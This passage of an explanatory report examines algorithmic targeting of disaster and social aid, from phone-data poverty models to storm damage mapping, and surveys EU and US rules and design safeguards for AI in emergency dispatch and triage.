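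Phone ownership matters more in some countries than in others. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) studied a GiveDirectly programme in southern Bangladesh, where only 4% of households had no phone and those households were no poorer than the rest. The household registries that poorer countries use to target aid also leave people out. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a review which found that the median registry covered 21% of households.

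### What the payments achieved

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, tested the effects of rural Novissi in a randomised trial of 49,083 eligible people. According to J-PAL's summary, the programme paid 27,673 of them monthly for five months from November 2020, with women receiving $15.50 a month and men $13. The other 21,410 received the same total as a lump sum from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that it was coming. The trial therefore tested the effect of paying people several months earlier.

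By May 2021, before the second group was paid, the first group had better food security, mental health and self-perceived economic status. The effects were small. The gain in food security was 0.064 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The payments were also small, totaling $65 to $77.50. The trial did not measure whether early payment prevented lasting harm, or how poor people whom the model had rejected fared.

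The researchers also tried to detect these gains from phone records but could not do so reliably. Phone records may therefore also miss sudden losses, which matters in an emergency because an agency needs to know who has just become worse off as well as who has been poor for years.

### Old models and sudden losses

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, compared models that predict well-being from phone records in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predictions and survey answers was 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets, only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security, and close to zero for income. Phone records are therefore much better at identifying people in long-term poverty than people who cannot feed their families this month.

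Novissi's first phase chose informal workers. This was worse than random selection at finding the poorest people, but it may have been a sensible way to find those whom the lockdown had put out of work. Replacing it with the phone model changed the programme's definition of need as well as its accuracy.

Models based on phone records also go out of date. In Togo, using a model and phone records from about 18 months earlier reduced the share of payments going to the poor by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. People change numbers too, and 21% of those in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

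*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 people in Haiti and found that the correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.438 to 0.366 after about two years. In the paper's table of results, a model trained on new data reached only 0.318, although Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert write that the old model did 15% to 30% worse than the new one. Wealth seems to have become harder to predict from phone use, perhaps because of the pandemic and the spread of messaging apps, and retraining did not solve this. Poorer people were also more likely to drop out, so the figures describe a group better off than the original sample.

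Surveys have a similar weakness. Survey scores rely on things like housing and possessions, which barely change when a shock suddenly makes people poorer, according to the World Bank's data blog. A more sophisticated algorithm cannot detect a change that is missing from its data, so after a flood or hurricane an agency needs evidence of the damage itself.

### Mapping storm damage from the air

GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) describes using aerial photographs to target cash aid after Hurricanes Fiona and Ian struck Puerto Rico and Florida in 2022. A US government agency photographed the affected areas before and after the storms. People labelled about 500 buildings as damaged or undamaged, looking for signs such as missing roof shingles and debris. Google's machine-learning model SKAI then used these examples to predict damage for hundreds of thousands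 of other buildings.

A second tool combined the results with government figures on income and food stamp use to find small areas with both high poverty and heavy damage. Food stamp recipients there who used a benefits app called Propel then got an invitation to enrol. Enrolment took about three minutes, and more than 90% of the people paid had their $700 within a day. The charity paid 4,748 households within weeks. In 2017, finding and paying 6,363 households in person after Hurricanes Harvey and Maria took seven months.

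The programme uses aerial photographs to select an area and the app to select households within it, so nobody inspects an applicant's home as FEMA often does. This is much faster, but a household with an undamaged home can receive money if its neighbours' homes are damaged, while a ruined house in a lightly damaged area is missed. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, makes the second point about low-income households. Aerial photographs also miss some kinds of harm, such as the effects of a power cut. One Florida recipient, who depended on refrigerated insulin, lost power for nearly two weeks and spent hundreds of dollars a week running a generator.

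GiveDirectly's account does not include error rates by building type or neighbourhood, which would be the best measure of equity for such a map. Water can destroy the inside of a house while leaving the roof intact, and trees can hide a mobile home. If errors like these are more common in poor or rural areas, adding poverty data will not correct them, because the affected areas will not appear damaged. An agency could check for these errors by sending inspectors to a random sample of buildings that the model rated undamaged.

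The app also excludes people. GiveDirectly acknowledges that the app missed undocumented immigrants, who are mostly ineligible for food stamps, and people without smartphones. For this reason, it describes the method as a supplement to other aid.

### Later payments in North Carolina and Jamaica

GiveDirectly used the method again after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 1,000 households would get $1,000 each in the first round. *Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the payments in western North Carolina. The charity paid 1,462 households there between October and December 2024, choosing areas it had classed as "high damage". Most were in Buncombe County, which contains Asheville.

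In June 2025 GiveDirectly paid another 639 households $2,200 each in five rural counties that Helene had also hit hard. This time any food stamp recipient in these counties who used the app could apply, and about 20 community health workers helped people enrol. The second round made the aid more equitable between urban and rural areas, but these families got their money about eight months after the first group.

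More than 90% of recipients surveyed found the cash easier to use than other aid. Families in the second round reported modest improvements in housing and food security, but their stress did not noticeably change. These results are weak evidence that the money caused the improvements. Only 21% of first-round recipients answered the survey, and the second-round results compare families before and after payment, with no comparison group of similar families who received no payment.

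After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in 2025, GiveDirectly chose five communities based on poverty, storm damage and how little other aid they had received, according to its *Donate to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa*. The last criterion can direct money to places that other agencies have overlooked.

### Equal predictions for unequal floods

Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, tried to build equity into the damage prediction itself. They trained a neural network on data about Bangladesh's 2022 floods, which affected 7.2 million people. The data covered 87 sub-districts in 11 districts. The network predicts the cost of the damage from factors such as flood depth, poverty and housing quality. During training, a second network predicts the district from the first network's internal calculations, and the first is penalised when that prediction is correct. This pushes the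 first network towards damage predictions that do not reveal the district.

The study's main measure of equity is the statistical parity difference, here the largest gap in average predicted damage between any two districts. This gap fell by 41.6%, from $6.54 million to $3.82 million. Reducing it made the model slightly less accurate, and the share of variation in damage that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.811 to 0.784.

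A parity difference of zero is the wrong aim when floods have harmed some districts much more than others. Suppose the average damage per sub-district is $12 million in one district and $4 million in another. A perfectly accurate model would have a parity difference of $8 million. A model that predicted $8 million for both would score zero, but if aid followed its predictions, the worse-hit district's share would fall from three quarters to half. In the real floods, Sunamganj district was 94% under water and suffered $159.6 million of damage, so an accurate model should predict large gaps between districts.

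Common principles of equity do not support the aim either. *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire, 2022) lists aid in proportion to need as one such principle. Aid given that way would send more money to the worse-hit districts, and giving priority to the worst-off usually would too.

Equalising predictions could be justified if the damage figures were biased against some districts. Yesmin and Akter argue that aid in Bangladesh has favoured politically visible cities and that models can learn this pattern. But their model predicts damage, and its inputs contain no record of past aid, so it had no such pattern to learn. They also note that the official assessment may undercount damage in remote areas. Equalising average predictions across districts would correct any such bias only by chance, whereas satellite checks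 of the undercounted areas would address it directly.

A better measure is the size of the model's errors in each region. In the Haor, a low-lying wetland region, the average error fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million. Elsewhere it rose by 36%, from $2.12 million to $2.89 million, so part of the apparent gain in equity came from making the estimates elsewhere less accurate. The model's final ranking also gives 40% of the weight to a vulnerability score based partly on poverty. That is a more transparent way to favour poor districts and does not require distorting the damage estimates.

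In any case, the figures are too unreliable to guide real aid. The test used only 17 sub-districts, fewer than two per district. The average damage given for the 87 sub-districts implies a total of about $708 million, yet the paper says its data match the official total of $405.5 million. Yesmin (2026), in *FairHealth*, has since added the method to a free software library and repeated the main results without mentioning this discrepancy.

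### Fast payment or accurate payment

An accurate survey takes time, and it uses money that could otherwise go to recipients. Hakimifar and colleagues describe planners in Haiti who could have assessed needs better by taking longer, but relief workers needed the data urgently.

The Bangladesh cash programme, which aimed to reach the poorest 21% of households, provides the best comparison of methods. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues found that a detailed survey score identified 52% of these households and phone records 32%. Communities' own choices identified 26%, barely better than the 21% expected from random choice, although communities were more likely to pick widows and widowers and may have had other kinds of hardship in mind. The survey was the most accurate method but expensive, so phone records did more good when the budget was small relative to the number of households to be screened.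 Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that this would be true of up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

Suppose 40,000 people register, a survey costs $10 per person, and phone scores cost almost nothing. Suppose also that each method is as accurate as in Togo's national simulation, so 50% of payments go to poor people if recipients are chosen by phone score and 63% if they are chosen by survey.

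| Programme | Poor people paid, phone scores | Poor people paid, survey |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, in payments of $100 | 5,000 | 3,780 |
| $3 million, in payments of $300 | 5,000 | 5,460 |

In the smaller programme, the survey uses 40% of the budget, so phone scores reach more poor people even if the survey takes no time. In the larger programme, the survey reaches 460 more poor people than phone scores do, but this advantage disappears if waiting for the survey reduces the value of each payment by more than about 8%. That could easily happen after a disaster because, as with FEMA's grants, a payment that arrives after an eviction cannot reverse it.

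The case for speed is weaker if the errors always fall on the same people. Every phone-based programme will miss a poor family with no phone, whereas one that a survey misses by chance may be found next time. An agency would limit this harm by paying a small first instalment by phone and then searching in person for those left out, provided it holds back enough money for the second round. GiveDirectly says it is exploring such a combination in the United States, with open applications and local staff alongside the app. The second round in North Carolina came close to this, but it still required enrolment through the app, so people who did not receive food stamps remained excluded.

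## Laws and design rules for systems that ration emergency help

Most of the systems described so far came into use before any law dealt with them by name. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 now places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, and it lists emergency dispatch and patient triage among them.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Point 5(d) of the AI Act's Annex III, as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities among those dispatches, or to triage emergency patients. According to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the Act does not ban such systems, but call centres will have to review some of their practices.

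The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of systems that count as high-risk and systems that do not. The draft appeared on 19 May 2026 and is not legally binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The public could comment until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

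| What the AI does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Listens to a live call and alerts the call taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Picks out life-threatening calls from those waiting in a queue | High-risk |
| Puts emergency department patients in order of priority | High-risk |
| Recommends where to send crews to contain a wildfire | High-risk |
| Interprets weather data to help a commander decide where fire crews should wait | Exempt, because people evaluate and confirm the result |
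| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not covered |
| Forecasts floods, with no link to dispatch | Not covered |

The first example closely resembles the Copenhagen software. It is high-risk even though the call taker makes the final decision, so a European dispatch centre could not avoid the Act on those grounds.

The exclusion of transcription is harder to defend. A centre that bought only a transcription tool could still have the problem Copenhagen had with callers who did not speak Danish, because a call taker who reads a wrongly transcribed symptom may assign the wrong priority.

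The distinction between the two wildfire tools is also slight, because staff make the decision in both cases. Ambulance positioning software would be a borderline case, but the kind used in Flevoland would probably count as high-risk, because an arrow showing the dispatcher which base to use looks more like a recommendation than background information. That software uses no machine learning, but the 2026 law that amended the Act lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among types of AI. The Act does not apply to a ventilator score that a doctor adds up by hand, even if many lives depend on it, because the score is not AI.

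Disaster aid comes under a separate entry, point 5(a), on essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats AI as high-risk if it assesses whether someone qualifies for a benefit or even just flags applications for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. Fraud-screening AI would therefore be high-risk in Europe even if a case worker reviewed every flag.

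### Duties under the Act and when they start

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires the company that makes a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The company must test the system before selling it, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. It must also consider harm to children and other vulnerable groups, and reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Other provisions set quality standards for training data and require checks for bias.

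The organisation that uses the system has its own duties, which are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A dispatch centre must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them
- report serious incidents
- stop using the system if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or rights

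Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess how the system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms each group faces, describe how people can complain, and send the results to the regulator.

These articles require agencies and companies to think about harm, but none of them sets a limit on missed emergencies or on the error gap between groups. Article 9 covers only risks that a company can reduce through design or technical information, so it doesn't require a software company to act if the nearest ambulance is 11 minutes away because the city has too few depots.

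The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for measuring rare events. Copenhagen would need more than seven years of calls to measure the software's accuracy for a small language group, so a centre that deleted its logs after six months could never measure it. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for longer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists them, and on 2 August 2028 for triage tools that are high-risk as medical devices. It is unclear whether hospitals will have to do the rights assessment for those triage tools, because Article 27 refers only to the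 Annex III route.

Older systems have even longer to comply. A company that put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A public dispatch centre could therefore install a 2027 model in 2029 and run it for a year without the Act's safeguards, while a private hospital could run an unchanged one indefinitely.

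### What a dispatcher needs to overrule the software

The Act relies heavily on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

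Awareness of automation bias may not change much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the law focuses on the companies that make AI and neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A dispatcher who knows about automation bias may still accept a bad prompt at the end of a night shift with ten callers waiting. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter says that many people treat human oversight as a cure-all even though humans do not always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how the AI reached them.

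Dispatchers need time to exercise real oversight, and how much they have depends on the decision. A caller whom the software rates as suitable for a nurse line can, by its own estimate, wait another minute while the dispatcher checks. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot, so a cardiac arrest alert should lead straight to a short question about breathing.

The dispatcher also needs information that most screens do not show. An explanation of what triggered the prompt may help, though the evidence is mixed. Knowing how often such prompts have been right, and hearing afterwards what happened to the patient, would probably be more useful. Dispatchers in Copenhagen and Seattle rarely got such feedback.

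**Authority** to overrule the software requires more than permission to ignore its prompts. A dispatcher who wrongly overrules a prompt has to explain a personal decision, while one who follows a bad prompt can blame the software. Unless managers treat the two mistakes alike, accepting the prompt is always safer for the dispatcher's career. Seattle's policy of not penalising dispatchers who ignore prompts is a good start, but managers would also have to ask why a dispatcher followed a plainly wrong prompt.

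Human oversight can correct some of the software's errors. In a hypothetical example, software recommends the nurse line for 10,000 callers a year and is wrong about 200 of them. If dispatchers reject half of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones, they send ambulances to 100 people who need them and 294 who do not. That is worthwhile if ambulances are available, but the other 100 people who need an ambulance are still referred to the nurse line.

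When alerts raise a caller's priority, as in Copenhagen, wrongly rejecting an alert is more dangerous than wrongly accepting one. This suggests that one dispatcher should be free to raise a priority at once, but that a colleague should have to review any decision to lower one on the software's advice. If the colleague spent one minute on each of the 10,000 transfers, this would take about 167 hours a year. With some exceptions, the Act already requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for emergency calls.

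A service can test how well dispatchers oversee its software by adding deliberately wrong prompts to simulated calls and counting how many the dispatchers reject. If they reject hardly any, the service should judge the software as if it made the decisions alone.

### US rules and the city dispatch centre

The United States appears to have no federal counterpart to point 5(d). The closest general rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for it, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. AI that FEMA used to decide on grants would presumably qualify. The memorandum does not bind a city's 911 centre, which is not a federal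 agency.

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. As issued in 2024, a rule based on this section required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule includes tools that involve no automation, so it covers a ventilator score worked out by hand, which the EU's AI Act does not.

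However, the duty to look for problems depends on the tool's inputs. A tool that does not use race as an input can still miss more emergencies among Black patients, and the duty would not necessarily lead a hospital to check for this. The rule also may not cover 911 call takers, because it concerns clinical decisions and many call centres belong to police departments or city governments.

State laws add little protection for callers. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. This requirement would cover an automated voice like the one in New Orleans, but probably not prompts like Seattle's, which only the dispatcher sees. The Act also bans AI intended to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent.

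Local rules mainly govern city dispatch centres, but a department can easily fail to apply them, as happened with Seattle's surveillance ordinance. Emily James, a paramedic, writes in DRJ that FEMA's guidance on AI in emergency management does not fill the gap. It covers accuracy, data and staff training, but does not require equity audits or reporting of results by group, and gives affected communities no way to challenge a system.

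### Thresholds and minimum guarantees

The laws leave agencies to decide how many wasted trips are worth making to catch one emergency. An agency that sets its thresholds by weighing the harm of a wasted trip against the harm of a missed emergency has to make that decision openly.

It also has to check that the software's probabilities are right for each group. Suppose a centre sends an ambulance whenever the estimated risk is above 2%, which treats a missed emergency as 49 times as bad as a wasted trip. If the software estimates only half the true risk for callers who speak through an interpreter, they get an ambulance only when their true risk is above 4%. The centre is then unintentionally treating a missed emergency among these callers as only 24 times as bad as a wasted trip.

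The main burden is getting the data needed for these checks. Any threshold implies a judgment about how many times worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip. Officials may object that no one can say whether the figure is 50 or 100, which is true, but an agency can publish a range and revise it if the results look wrong. A more practical difficulty is that the right threshold rises when ambulances are scarce, so two identical callers may be treated differently an hour apart. A few published levels, such as "normal" and "severe shortage", would be easier to explain than a threshold that changes throughout the day.

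A **minimum guarantee** protects people whose poor service an average can hide. It may lead to more deaths elsewhere, as the two-town example showed, and it may be impossible to meet without new depots. *Structural Ethical Infeasibility in AI-Enabled Infrastructure Systems* partly addresses this by separating rules that must always hold from rules that apply only in certain conditions, such as a disaster. A service might promise a crew within 15 minutes on normal days, but in a disaster promise only to reassess each waiting patient every 30 minutes. The second promise requires nurses and phone lines, which a city can usually add faster than ambulances.

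Officials may declare a disaster whenever the normal guarantee becomes inconvenient. To prevent this, the rule should specify in advance which measurement, such as the number of calls waiting, triggers the weaker guarantee, and when the normal one returns.

### Results by group and follow-up

James wants agencies to report results by area, income, race and primary language. Such reports could expose a feedback loop. If software sends more ambulances to rich areas, the next version may learn from the resulting records that fast responses there are normal.

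Agencies will need to interpret these reports with care. A service that compares ten groups on four measures every month makes 480 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 24 will look like real gaps by chance alone. Publishing several years together, with the margin of error, would prevent most false alarms but delay the discovery of a real problem.

Privacy rules and missing data also make it hard to check for bias. Dispatchers rarely know a caller's ethnicity and should not spend time asking. The amended EU Act lets companies and agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they may not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing could hinder independent audits, which would be the most credible. A caller's language is less sensitive and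 easier to record, so a dispatch centre could begin with that.

**Following up with everyone turned away** helps a service find errors it would otherwise miss. For a nurse line with 10,000 callers a year, ten-minute follow-up calls would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. Unlike a later search of hospital records, a call within a few hours can also catch a patient who is getting worse.

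Some people who do not answer will be asleep or at a clinic, but others may have collapsed. If 15% did not answer and the service sent someone to check on each of them, it would make 1,500 visits a year, or about four a day. When crews are short, those visits could delay help for someone known to be in danger. A reasonable compromise would be to call a second time and visit only people who live alone or have a serious condition.

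### Silent trials and doubtful cases

**Running software silently** on real cases, with its output hidden from staff, shows how often it would have been right without the risk of misleading them. James suggests first checking the training data to see who is missing from it and how long different income groups waited in the past.

In a silent trial, the software analyzes live calls but dispatchers don't see its results, so if it works, people go without its benefits. If a tool would save six lives a year, a six-month trial would mean three deaths that it could have prevented. It is also troubling for a computer to detect a likely cardiac arrest while nobody tells the dispatcher. Testing on recorded calls avoids both problems because those cases are over, but the recordings may be out of date. A short silent trial is still justified for most tools, because nobody knows beforehand whether the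 software will save lives or cause deaths.

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the output, and staff response was the weak point in Copenhagen. Agencies therefore need a second stage in which only some staff see the output, and they should measure patient outcomes as well as dispatchers' actions.

**Sending the faster response by default in doubtful cases** protects people whose calls the software or the call taker cannot interpret. "Doubtful" needs a narrow definition, such as a dropped call, a language the software does not support, or a difference between the dispatcher's assessment and the software's. In a city with 300 medical calls a day, if 5% were doubtful and each took up an ambulance for an hour, the rule would use at most 15 ambulance-hours a day, less than one ambulance running around the clock.

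The rule works only while most cases are clear. If half of all calls counted as doubtful, the faster response would soon become slow for everyone. The rule also does not suit ventilators, where giving one patient the benefit of the doubt can take the machine from another. A service might also use the rule as an excuse not to hire interpreters, who can find out what is wrong as well as how urgent it is.

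### Appeals, disclosure and switching off

An appeal helps only if it **ends before the harm becomes permanent**. The EU's rights assessment has to describe how people can complain, but Article 27 sets no deadline for an answer. The time available varies widely:

| Decision | When harm can become permanent | Review that could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise a cardiac arrest | Within minutes | None, so the original rule has to be cautious |
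| Sending a caller to a nurse line | Within hours | A new assessment whenever the caller rings back |
| Taking away a ventilator | Within minutes of removal | A second opinion before removal |
| Refusing a grant after a flood | Within weeks or months | A first payment while the appeal is open |

Fast reviews need staff on call, and first payments will sometimes go to people who do not qualify. More seriously, appeals favour people who are confident, speak the language and know they can object, so an appeal system could widen the gap it is supposed to narrow. Automatic reviews avoid much of this bias. For example, a service could reassess every patient who has waited more than an hour, whether or not the patient complains.

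**Disclosure** lets the public question a system before it causes harm. James notes that people who wait longer because of an algorithm are not notified, whereas people refused a loan receive a letter. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, though Article 26 does not say when they must be told. A five-second announcement at the start of every call would be a mistake, because it would reduce a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by almost 1%. A public notice, together with published error rates, would inform people without delaying their care.

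Disclosure can also frighten people, as the false reports about New Orleans may have done. But if an agency says nothing, the public has to rely on other people's accounts. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, an AI-generated summary that should be read with some caution, reports that the city used its tool for three years without informing callers. An early, plain explanation would have made the later false reports easier to correct. Fraud checks are an exception because publishing their exact rules would help thieves, but an agency can still publish how many honest applicants the checks have delayed.

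Finally, an agency should **set the conditions for switching the system off** before putting it into use. Once a department has paid for software and praised it in public, managers have reasons to explain away bad results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". In a dispatch centre, staff must be able to return at once to their ordinary script, so they have to keep practising without the software.

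When errors are rare, it is hard to choose how many should trigger a shutdown of the software. Suppose a nurse line takes 800 callers a month and normally misses one emergency per 1,000. A rule that stops the software after three missed emergencies in a month would stop it by chance about once every 21 months, even if the error rate stayed the same. If the error rate rose fourfold, the rule would have only a 62% chance of stopping the software in the first month. Switching the software off can also lead to deaths if it performs better than the staff working alone. A sensible rule would therefore trigger an urgent review and a second check of every transfer, and stop the software only if there is a clear fault or a bad result continues.

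### Race or neighbourhood as an input

When an audit finds that a system underestimates one group's risk, the most direct remedy is to add group membership to the system's inputs. Many people object to this even when the aim is to help.

Three thousand callers report the same symptoms to a service that sends an ambulance if the risk of an emergency is above 5%. Sixty of the 1,000 callers in group A are having an emergency (6%), as are 60 of the 2,000 in group B (3%).

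| What the system knows | Ambulances sent | Emergencies reached | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Symptoms and group | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Symptoms and a relevant medicine | 900 | 90 | 30 |

With symptoms alone, everyone's estimated risk is 4%, so nobody gets an ambulance at once. Adding the patient's group raises the estimate for group A to 6% and halves the number of missed emergencies. In the last row, the dispatcher asks whether the patient takes a certain medicine. Of the 900 callers who say yes, 90 are having an emergency, so their risk is 10%. Asking this question finds more emergencies with fewer ambulances than using the group does, and also helps people in group B.

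Race usually predicts risk because it is linked to something else, such as untreated illness or poor access to a doctor. A system that uses race treats two people of different races differently even if they are alike in every way that affects their health. The link can also change over time or differ between cities, so a correction for race that is accurate in one place may do harm in another. The legal objection to race-based cut-offs for ventilators would also apply to these systems.

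Refusing to use race also harms patients when a hospital knows that its score underestimates Black patients' risk and has no better measurement, because some of them will keep losing treatment they should have had. A temporary correction for race could be justified on medical grounds if the error is large and well measured, and if the correction expires on a fixed date unless new data support it. Meanwhile, the hospital would have to look for a better measurement.

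Sometimes a system predicts the wrong thing, and correcting it requires no extra input. James cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used health care algorithm that used past spending to estimate need. Black patients had received less care, so the algorithm directed fewer resources to them than to White patients who were no sicker. Predicting illness instead of spending addresses the cause of that error without adding race to the model.

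The law already distinguishes, to some extent, between using sensitive data to test a system and using it to make decisions. The EU's provision on sensitive data allows its use to find and correct bias but requires that the data be deleted afterwards, which suits an audit better than a live input. The US health rule, as issued, did not ban race as an input outright, but it required hospitals to examine the tools that used it. An agency should therefore collect race data for audits even if its software never uses a patient's race to make a decision. Without that data, the agency cannot know whether ignoring race has made the system fair.

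Using neighbourhood as a criterion is easier to defend when a city places ambulance stations than when a dispatcher ranks callers. A city placing a station is choosing between neighbourhoods, so past neglect of an area is directly relevant. When a dispatcher ranks two callers, using neighbourhood as a proxy for disadvantage would favour a rich resident of a poor district over a poor resident of a rich one. Cities can use neighbourhood to decide where to station help, and the patient's condition to decide who gets it first.
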